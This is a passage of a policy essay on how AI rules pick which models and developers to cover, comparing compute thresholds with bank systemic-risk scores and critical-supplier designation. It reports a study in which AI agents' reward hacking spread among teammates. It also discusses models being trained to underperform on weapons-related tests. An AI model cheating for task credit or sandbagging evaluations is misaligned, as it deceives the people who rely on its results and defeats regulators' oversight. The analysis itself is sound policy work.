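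One objection to the revenue test is that small firms can build dangerous models too. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply with the law, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do. A company also doesn't have to be very large to obtain the necessary compute. At full rated speed, roughly 1,000 A100 processors could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year and roughly 10,000 could reach 10^26, and newer chips are faster.

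SB 53 partly addresses this reply. A small company that passes 10^26 FLOP must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, though it need not assess catastrophic risks. It has no duties under the law if it stays below that threshold. If Anthropic can now build leading models with less compute than that, smaller companies will presumably learn to do so too, and a purely developer-based rule would miss them.

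A company's size is more useful for deciding how much it must do than whether its models deserve attention. A sensible combination would require large developers to apply their frameworks to all their highly capable models, and keep a separate model-based test for other developers. To cover a small firm with a very efficient model, that test would need something besides compute, such as the EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities.

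A test based on a developer's spending on AI research would cover well-funded laboratories that have no revenue. But it would be harder to administer, because companies and the state would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

### The yearly review of definitions

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, to keep the law responsive to technological advances (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The September amendments removed this power. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, which has to pass a new law to change them.

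Requiring legislation to change the threshold gives companies more certainty and leaves an important political decision with elected legislators, but it is slow. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and it took effect the following year. If the Legislature acted on the report at the same pace, a new threshold would not apply until 2028. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold without new legislation.

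The department has to consider three definitions. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. These aims are all relative, but the current definitions use fixed numbers.

The law's text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, also tells the department what to weigh. It must look at similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. It must take into account the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and public bodies. The remaining criteria are practical:

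- *Early determination.* A company should be able to tell, if possible before it trains or releases a model, whether the law will apply.
- *Simplicity.* It should be easy to work out whether the law covers a person or model.
- *Outside verification.* People other than the developer should be able to check the answer.

Compute does well on the first of these and fairly well on the second, but outsiders struggle to verify it as long as companies keep their figures secret. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated its compute. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies with published accounts, and because the test uses the previous year's figure, a company's status is settled in advance.

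A direct test of capabilities would follow the frontier more closely than either, but it conflicts with the first criterion because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The department could still recommend a capability test, since it only has to take the criteria into account, but the criteria give it a reason to stay with inputs such as compute and money.

As a compromise, the Department of Technology could consider pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on this measure, though his concern was the pace of AI development and not the scope of California's law. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can help to forecast how strong a model will be after initial training,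 but warns of drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so two models with the same loss could end up with quite different abilities.

For its first review, the California Department of Technology said it would consider only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. Unfortunately, this meant commenters could not know about the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's disclosure of its training compute. The department can still take both into account, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

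### The November 2026 recommendations

The break-in also led to a separate, much broader review. In September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security. The state's Government Operations Agency then consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and published its recommendations on 18 November.

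The agency went well beyond a new compute threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the report, calls for the state to set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, so the rules would cover tests like OpenAI's. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models. The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

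Taken literally, standards for all AI companies would impose the basic duties regardless of SB 53's compute and revenue tests, so even a two-person firm with a small translation model would have to meet them. But the announcement also describes the independent oversight as for "powerful" models, and someone would have to define that word. Its recommendations include no compute or revenue figure, so legislators could again face the question of which companies to cover when they draft a bill.

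The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A shutdown provision was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. As late as June 2026, CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one and concluded that the idea had lost support.

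The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is also due in January, so legislators could consider the new standards and the thresholds together.

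## The global bank score and the single compute figure

The EU presumes systemic risk from one number, and California's test uses two. Bank supervisors combine thirteen numbers into a score for the damage that the failure of each of the world's largest banks would do. The FSB publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, every November. The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

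### How the score works

The method comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors. Its rule, *Global systemically important banks*, sorts the indicators into five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score.

| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the whole score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including some commitments that are not on the balance sheet (20%) |
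| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims outside the home country (10%); liabilities outside it (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms (6.67%); liabilities to them (6.67%); securities the bank has issued (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%); payments (6.67%); underwriting of shares and bonds (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Face value of derivatives traded off exchanges (6.67%); "level 3" assets, which are hard to value because they have no market price (6.67%); securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67%) |

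For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, expressed in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

indicator score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's exposures therefore scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, except that substitutability can count for no more than 500. Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 300 for interconnectedness, 600 for substitutability, 100 for complexity and 200 for cross-jurisdictional activity:

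without the cap: (200 + 300 + 600 + 100 + 200) ÷ 5 = 280

with the cap: (200 + 300 + 500 + 100 + 200) ÷ 5 = 260

A bank becomes a G-SIB at a score of 130 points. "Buckets" 100 points wide then determine how much extra common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, it must hold. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of thresholds and data, lists the extra requirement as 1 percent from 130 points, 1.5 percent from 230, 2 percent from 330, 2.5 percent from 430 and 3.5 percent from 530. The bank in the example is in the second bucket with or without the cap. In 2026 the lowest bucket has 16 banks, the next two have seven and five, and the fourth has only JPMorgan Chase. The top bucket is empty and is meant to discourage JPMorgan from growing into it.

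The score deliberately leaves out how likely a bank is to fail. A cautious bank and a reckless one with the same indicators get the same score, because the extra capital is supposed to make failure less likely. The European Commission reasons similarly when it refuses to let safeguards exempt a model from the AI Act's rule.

### A share of a growing total

The cut-off of 130 has not changed since supervisors set it using data from the end of 2012, but the amount in euros that it represents changes every year. The sample's total exposures grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. If a bank's exposures had stayed at €900 billion throughout, its size score would have fallen from 136 to 80.

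Because the scores are relative, they would not change if every bank in the sample doubled all its activities, even though each failure would do more damage. A bank's score also depends on things it cannot control. For example, when one bank corrects its data, every other bank's score changes slightly. *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring*, which examined data on 119 banks, criticises the method because exchange rates and other banks' actions drive the scores, and proposes adjusted scores that depend mainly on what each bank does.

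Supervisors originally wanted to hold the sample totals fixed for three years at a time, so that a bank that wanted to lower its score would have a stable target. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013), an earlier version of the standard, says supervisors dropped this plan because they could not adequately remove the effect of exchange rates and because banks' scores might have jumped whenever the totals were updated.

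### Equal weights and unequal influence

The cap on substitutability corrects a problem that supervisors found when they tried the method on three years of data. The category affected the results more than they had intended, because a few banks dominate payments, underwriting and custody. *Systemic Risk Score* (2013) explains that if banks' scores vary much more in one category than in the others, that category largely determines their ranking, even when all the weights are equal. The paper recommends standardising the categories, which means rescaling each one so that its scores are equally spread out, but the Basel Committee chose the cap instead.

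The cap makes a large difference to some banks. *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017), a paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, gives indicator scores for the end of 2015. JPMorgan's substitutability scores average about 1,091. Without the cap, its overall score would have been 582, in the top bucket, instead of 464.

The cap also hides changes among the banks that are hardest to replace. JPMorgan was about to stop settling trades in US government securities, which would leave Bank of New York Mellon as the only provider. The Office of Financial Research complained that this would not raise Bank of New York Mellon's score. No indicator measured settlement directly, and the bank was already well above the cap.

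Unequal influence is also a problem within categories. At the end of 2024, the whole sample held only €756 billion of level 3 assets, so a bank that bought €7.5 billion more of them would add between 6 and 7 points to its overall score. The same amount in ordinary domestic loans would add about 0.1 points, because it would be divided by a total of €112 trillion. This fifty-to-one ratio results from dividing by totals of very different sizes. Nobody chose it, although it may be sensible to treat assets that are hard to value as more dangerous.

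### Would size have been enough?

The Basel Committee preferred many indicators because they capture more of the ways a bank's failure can do harm and give more robust results than a small set. Size matters in itself, since other banks take longer to replace a large bank's business and its collapse damages confidence more. But size does not show whether a bank provides a service that few others offer.

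In the Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk*, Haubrich and DeKoning (2017) found that size alone explained just over 90 percent of the variation in banks' scores, so the other twelve indicators can look almost redundant statistically. Some of this is automatic, since size makes up a fifth of the score, and large banks also tend to have more foreign business and more dealings with other banks.

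The few largest banks account for much of the fit. Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated* (2018), an analysis of US bank holding companies, found that size explained 87 percent of the variation among all 40 but only 22 percent among the 34 with assets below $500 billion. JPMorgan is clearly more important than a regional lender, but a threshold has to separate banks in the middle, where size is a much poorer guide.

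State Street and U.S. Bancorp illustrate the difference. State Street holds securities for other institutions, while U.S. Bancorp is a more conventional bank. The table gives their category scores at the end of 2015, which are averages of the indicator scores.

| | State Street | U.S. Bancorp |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 | 65 |
| Interconnectedness | 90 | 45 |
| Substitutability | 614, capped at 500 | 52 |
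| Complexity | 61 | 32 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 59 | 11 |
| **Overall score** | **148** | **41** |

U.S. Bancorp was twice as large as State Street but had less than a third of its score. A size threshold low enough to include State Street would also have caught five other US companies, none of which scored above 44. These figures are about ten years old, and size may matter less now. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese report on the latest list, describes how the influence of size on the scores has weakened in recent years. The FSB said that complexity had the largest effect on changes in the 2026 scores.

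Supervisors also use size to choose most of the banks they examine, before using the full score to decide which of them to designate. The sample consists mainly of the 75 largest banks by exposures, plus the previous year's G-SIBs and any banks that national supervisors add.

### The case for compute

In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed a similar division of labour for AI models, with compute as the first filter. Compute is a single figure that companies can calculate cheaply and early, and outsiders can check it. Its connection with risk is indirect. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to improve its capabilities, and more capable models tend to pose more risk.

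Each of these links is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation of 0.8 and that nothing else connected compute with risk. Compute would then have a correlation with risk of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Compute could still be useful for deciding which models to examine, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what safeguards each one needs.

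Heim and Koessler also argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, and usually a less dangerous one. Better algorithms can achieve the same capabilities with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regarded this as natural progress, not evasion. The distinction matters for judging a developer's motives, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is equally dangerous whether or not the developer intended to evade it.

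Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. The 2024 estimate of training cost was about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, counting only chip rental for the final training run. But the computation a dollar buys was doubling roughly every 2.1 years. At that pace, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026, and the EU's threshold would protect small companies less each year.

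### What training compute misses

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked how limited a role such thresholds should have. They expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and several developments have since weakened it.

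Better algorithms can bring a model below a compute threshold without making it less capable. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 0.9 × 10^25 in two years, just below the EU's threshold. The actual rate is hard to measure from outside the AI companies, but McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which confirms that a model can now be at the frontier without an exceptionally large training run.

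The disclosure also casts doubt on an industry proposal. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 lobbying paper, urged the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the existing one would include models less capable than those the Act was meant to cover. At that level, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would probably have fallen outside the presumption. The paper had a point about weaker models, but the higher threshold would also have excluded some of the strongest ones.

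Training after the main run can improve a model far more than the compute it uses suggests. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's main run and about 1 percent more for fine-tuning, as was typical, the model would stay under the EU's threshold but might perform like an unimproved model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice, the difference between models is smaller because leading developers improve all their models this way. It matters most when one developer is much better at this than another.

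Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem, because the smaller model benefits from compute that its own total leaves out. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates a trillion tokens of training text, this takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 10^24 FLOP, which excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model.

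The Commission counts compute used to generate some synthetic data, which captures part of this. Industry objects that the figure is hard to calculate, because developers discard much of the text they generate and cannot easily separate out the compute used for the rest. This is a reasonable objection to the figure's precision, but leaving out synthetic data altogether would make the total less informative as developers come to rely more on such data.

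Many models perform better when they can use more compute on a question, for example by reasoning at length or trying several approaches. The training total doesn't include this compute, so two customers can get quite different capabilities from the same model. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that rapid growth in compute used this way would derail governance by training-compute thresholds. That seems too strong if the threshold is only a first filter, because a model still needs good training to benefit from the extra compute, but it is a serious objection to treating the training figure as a measure of what a model can do.

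### The criteria in Annex XIII

The EU does not rely entirely on compute. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model on other grounds, Annex XIII of the AI Act tells it to take seven criteria into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by such things as the cost, time or energy used;
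- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capabilities, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to have a high impact if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

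The list resembles the beginnings of a G-SIB score, without weights, a formula or an overall cut-off. Only the reach criterion includes a number. Passing 10,000 business users is enough to meet that criterion, but it does not classify the model or oblige the provider to notify anyone. The list gives no figure for end-users, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

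The criteria are also not independent. For many language models, parameters and training tokens largely determine compute, so the first three criteria mostly describe the same thing. If the Commission gave all seven equal weight, the scale of training would make up three-sevenths of the score and evaluations of capability only one-seventh. This overlap does little harm in a list of things to consider, but it would badly unbalance a formula based on that list.

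### What a score for models would need

The Act lets the Commission specify and update the Annex XIII criteria, so it could probably make them more precise without new legislation. A score would give providers more certainty than an open list, but creating one would take more work than adding weights to the criteria.

The most important choice is whether to average. Averaging makes some sense for banks because all five categories describe the consequences of one event, the bank's failure. But low scores in other categories can still offset an extreme score in one. A bank with 600 for interconnectedness and zero for everything else would average 120 and not be designated. Similarly, if an AI model gave expert help with biological weapons but had few users and handled only text, its small reach would offset its dangerous ability in the average.

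A better design would test capability and reach separately, and designate any model that meets either test. Heim and Koessler suggested something similar, combining compute with evaluations to find the most capable models and with user numbers to find the most widely used. The reach test would also include how many services depend on a model and how easily they could switch to another.

The two tests would also need different scales. Market shares suit reach, because a model's failure affects more people if more of them depend on it, but they do not suit dangerous capabilities. If five models offered equal help to an attacker, each would have a fifth of the total, or 2,000 points. If five more models caught up, each would drop to 1,000, although attackers would have twice as many to choose from. Capability therefore needs an absolute scale, such as whether a model can complete a particular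 attack. Exchange rates, one reason supervisors stopped using fixed totals to score banks, would not affect this scale.

Someone would then have to collect comparable data. For the end-2025 exercise, banks have 59 pages of reporting instructions. Supervisors check the data from June to August, and the Basel Committee publishes each sampled bank's indicators and the totals, so that anyone can reproduce the scores. AI developers often keep even their training compute secret. The Commission would also need information about models it might never designate, just as supervisors collect data from more than 75 banks to identify 29. This would burden smaller providers unless the first round of reporting were very light.

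The Commission should also expect to get the first version wrong. Bank supervisors found the problem with substitutability by trying the method on data from 2009 to 2011, before higher capital requirements depended on the scores. The AI Office could likewise calculate scores for a year or two without legal consequences and look for models with implausibly high or low scores.

### Benchmarks and balance sheets

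A common objection to any such score is that capability benchmarks are less reliable than banks' accounts. There is good evidence that they are less stable. The industry paper says that models quickly reach the top of existing benchmarks, that new tests keep replacing old ones, and that developers lack standard methods for running them. The paper's industry backers regard capability evaluations as the best measure in principle, but they accepted compute for the time being because it offered more legal certainty.

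Bank indicators also change, but slowly. In 2013 the Basel Committee replaced a measure of funding with one of securities outstanding, and a later revision added trading volume. A saturated benchmark is a more basic problem, because it no longer separates the models that a regulator most needs to compare. If nine models score 90 percent and a tenth scores 98, a G-SIB-style calculation gives the best model 1,079 points and each of the others 991, a small gap even if the last few questions were the ones that mattered.

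The evidence on manipulation is more mixed. Heim and Koessler noted that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable. A bank can also adjust its figures around a reporting date, but its loans also appear in the borrowers' accounts, auditors examine both sets of accounts, and accounting standards define what to record. It is much harder to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because its developer had trained it to underperform.

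Commercial pressure gives developers some reason not to understate their models' abilities. They like to advertise high scores in mathematics or programming, so a company that reported poor results to the Commission while boasting to customers would soon attract attention. This pressure does not apply to tests of help with weapons, where a low score is good publicity and also helps the developer avoid regulatory attention. For those tests, the regulator should choose the questions, keep them secret and have independent evaluators run them with the model's safeguards switched off. The risk of understated scores is therefore a good reason not to let developers' own benchmark results determine designation automatically, but a much weaker argument against evaluations that a regulator controls.

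### Compute as a first filter

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also proposes using compute only as a filter and basing decisions about safeguards on capability tests. Ideally, those decisions would be based on estimates of the risk itself, as in US aviation rules, which limit certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable for that, so the paper recommends using them mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

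If a filter catches a harmless model, the provider has to file some paperwork and run some tests, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may go unexamined until something goes wrong. A filter should therefore have a fairly low threshold and light duties, with heavier duties reserved for models that later tests show to be dangerous. Catching a harmless model is a more serious error in a final test, because the model could face permanent restrictions.

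Under the AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers all the duties in Article 55 before the Commission has evaluated anything, so compute is more than a filter. This is defensible because much of what Article 55 requires is evaluation, and the mitigation required depends on what the provider finds. Security also has to be in place before anyone tries to steal the model.

Below 10^25 FLOP, a model gets no such scrutiny unless the Commission designates it. The Commission has announced no designations so far, so compute alone currently determines whether a small but highly capable model is scrutinized. The Commission could change this by requiring a short notification at a lower level of compute, followed by a standard set of capability tests. It would then have a regular way to find the AI equivalent of State Street, a bank that would have been well down the list in a ranking by size.

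## Critical technology suppliers and dependence on AI models

A company outside finance can be as hard to replace as State Street. Banks and insurers increasingly run their systems on a few cloud companies' computers, so a fault at one supplier can disrupt many firms at once. In October 2025, for example, a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

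The EU and the UK now designate critical technology suppliers. Both try to measure dependence directly, so their rules are a useful test of whether regulators should single out an AI developer because others depend on it.

### How the EU chooses critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation from 2022, covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) to financial firms. The three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, can jointly designate a supplier as critical. They consider how much damage its failure would do, how important the firms that depend on it are, whether those firms use it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

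The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-stage test. The first stage is numerical, and a supplier must pass every part of it. The second stage relies mostly on judgement.

| Criterion | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of failure | Supports at least 10% of the firms in one category, such as insurers, and these firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets | How badly an interruption would affect these firms; reliance on shared subcontractors |
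| Importance of dependent firms | Supports a global systemically important bank, three other systemic banks, or one of those with a very high score; also supports a systemic market institution, such as a clearing house, or three other systemic firms | How much these firms depend on one another |
| Critical functions | No separate test, because the other tests only count services that support critical or important functions | Whether the service is critical to the firms' activities |
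| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in one category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move | Whether real alternatives exist |

Suppose a supplier serves 30 of a country bloc's 200 insurers, or 15 percent. If those insurers hold only 4 percent of the sector's assets, the supplier fails the first test and the process stops.

Unlike the Basel score for banks, DORA's method does not let a high result in one category make up for low results in others. Its weakness is that, on a literal reading, a supplier that every bank in Europe relied on would escape designation if no systemically important firm outside banking used it.

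Companies responding to the consultations complained that the 10 percent thresholds were too low and would lead to many designations. Some suggested starting with a higher threshold and lowering it later. Others wanted a more concrete test of substitutability, such as whether moving to another supplier would take more than 12 months and cost at least 5 percent of a firm's annual technology budget. The Commission kept its 10 percent thresholds and left "highly difficult" undefined.

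The data come mainly from registers in which financial firms record their ICT contracts. The authorities can therefore compare reports from hundreds of customers to determine whether a supplier meets the thresholds, whereas an AI developer assesses itself by adding up its training compute.

If the authorities provisionally conclude that a supplier is critical, they must notify the supplier. Article 31 of DORA, reproduced by Springlex (2022), gives the supplier six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. The article also requires the authorities to consider a corporate group's services together, so a company cannot avoid designation by dividing its contracts among subsidiaries.

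A designated supplier pays annual fees and is subject to ongoing supervision, according to Linklaters' *DORA designating critical ICT third party service providers*. Supervisors examine whether its governance and risk management are good enough to keep its services running. These duties suit a supplier whose failure is the main danger.

### The first list and the missing AI developers

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports that the three authorities published their first designations on 18 November 2025, after considering suppliers' replies. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the data-centre company Equinix, the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the market-data supplier Bloomberg. The number was still 19 when the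 UK made its first designations in July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although DORA does not exempt AI developers. This may be partly because the authorities used registers that financial firms had submitted earlier in 2025, and firms have come to rely more on AI since then.

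The criteria also make it hard for a developer to qualify. If 15 percent of EU insurers, holding 20 percent of the sector's assets, used one developer's model to settle claims, the developer would pass the tests for the effect of its failure. It might also have enough systemically important customers. But it would fail the substitutability test if nearly all insurers could switch to another model within a month.

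The developer's role could also be hard to see. If insurers bought the model through Microsoft's cloud, their contracts would be with Microsoft, and the developer would be a subcontractor. The Commission says the authorities should assess subcontractors too, but to do so they need to know which model each service uses.

Looking only for suppliers with many customers misses some that cause disruption. After the first designations, the trade publication A-Team Insight pointed out that companies outside the list had caused disruptive incidents. Some such omissions are inevitable because the criteria, like the Basel score, leave out how likely a failure is.

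### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as "critical third parties", generally on the recommendation of the financial regulators. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* explains that the process takes about six months, half of it after the Treasury first writes to the supplier. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) shares oversight of designated suppliers with the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority. The regulators periodically review whether each supplier still meets the criteria, but only the Treasury can remove a designation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

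The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered cloud businesses owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to remain small, though the law sets no limit.

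The UK designates companies as critical suppliers, but regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. Some suppliers also have other businesses. BlackRock, for example, manages money as well as supplying investment technology to other institutions. The same approach would suit an AI developer, because regulators could oversee the version of a model that banks use without supervising the developer's research or consumer chatbot.

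The Treasury has not yet designated any company whose main business is AI models. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It has since made decisions on the largest cloud companies but not on the independent AI laboratories.

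Three of the designated cloud companies belong to groups that develop their own AI models. The Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, limits oversight to systemic services but does not say whether these include AI models.

UK financial firms have become more dependent on outside AI. In the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35 percent in 2024 (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside systems, compared with 77 percent for their own. Forty percent considered critical dependence on suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected it to be one within three years.

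These figures show dependence on suppliers in general, not on any one model. They would include a bank's fraud detector from a specialist company, even if it didn't use a model from a leading laboratory. The survey is a stronger argument for collecting better information than for designating OpenAI or Anthropic now.

### Connections between models

Banks are connected mostly by money they owe one another, but products built on AI models can be connected even if their owners have never done business together.

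The simplest connection is a shared model. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a widely used language model whose biased outputs affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. A faulty update could also cause problems in many products overnight, because a developer can change the model behind thousands of them at once.

Different models can also depend on the same cloud provider. A bank might buy one model for everyday use and another as a backup without realising that both run in the same data centre. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three cloud providers made up 73 percent of all the cloud providers firms named, while the top three model providers made up 44 percent of the model providers named, so counting only model developers would have understated the concentration. DORA's focus on shared subcontractors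 would help to identify these shared dependencies.

Problems from dependence on the same chips would develop more slowly. If a major manufacturer stopped production, developers could keep running models on the chips they already had. But they would find it harder to add capacity, including for customers leaving a failed competitor.

Distillation can pass on a larger model's abilities and also its mistakes, including false statements that nobody removed from its outputs. Two products from unrelated suppliers could fail in the same way because their models were distilled from the same larger model, and a register of contracts would not show this connection.

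Even models with no obvious common source often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed about 33 percent of the time.

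Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. If this also holds for the models that banks use, a bank that chooses two suppliers with highly accurate models may be less protected than it appears.

The effect on a backup can be large. Suppose that each of two models misses 10 percent of fraudulent payments. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 percent:

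0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But if the second model misses half of the payments that the first one misses, both will miss 5 percent:

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

The 60 percent figure cannot be used in this calculation because it describes how often two models agree when both are wrong. Some of that agreement could also come from errors in a benchmark's answer key, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how much models' errors overlap before treating one model as a backup for another or a check on it.

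AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, can also influence one another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. "Reward hacking" means getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents continued to cheat on new tasks.

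In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the rest. That difference could partly reflect something the neighbours had in common, but the experiments in which agents first worked alone and then saw a teammate cheat make it much more likely that behaviour spreads. They do not show how often this happens among agents from different companies doing ordinary work.

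Agents in financial markets could herd without observing one another. If many traders used similar models, the models might all respond to bad news by selling. Falling prices could then prompt more sales, faster than people could intervene. The Bank of England is working with foreign authorities on simulations of this kind of herding, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Bank mentioned that work after the Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait and see" approach. Its deputy governor rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

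### Algorithmic monoculture

Heavy reliance on one algorithm can be harmful even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse employers that can rank applicants using either their own recruiters or a shared algorithm. Each employer may do best by choosing the algorithm, yet together they may hire worse people than if they had all used less accurate recruiters.

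A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two employers each have one vacancy, they choose in random order, and one applicant is outstanding. A shared algorithm identifies this person 70 percent of the time. Each employer's recruiters do so only 50 percent of the time, but they make their mistakes independently of the other employer's recruiters.

If both use their recruiters, the outstanding applicant is overlooked only when both teams make a mistake:

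1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

So one of the employers hires this person 75 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the figure drops to 70 percent, because the second employer repeats the first one's mistake.

Neither employer has a reason to go back to its recruiters. When both use the algorithm, each has a 35 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant. An employer that went back to its recruiters would succeed half the time if it chose first. If it chose second, it would succeed only when the algorithm missed the applicant and its recruiters noticed them, which happens 15 percent of the time. The average is 32.5 percent, slightly worse than staying with the algorithm.

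The result is the same if both employers start with recruiters. Each then has a 37.5 percent chance, but an employer that switches to the algorithm alone raises its chance to 52.5 percent. Both therefore adopt the algorithm and end up worse off than if both had kept using recruiters.

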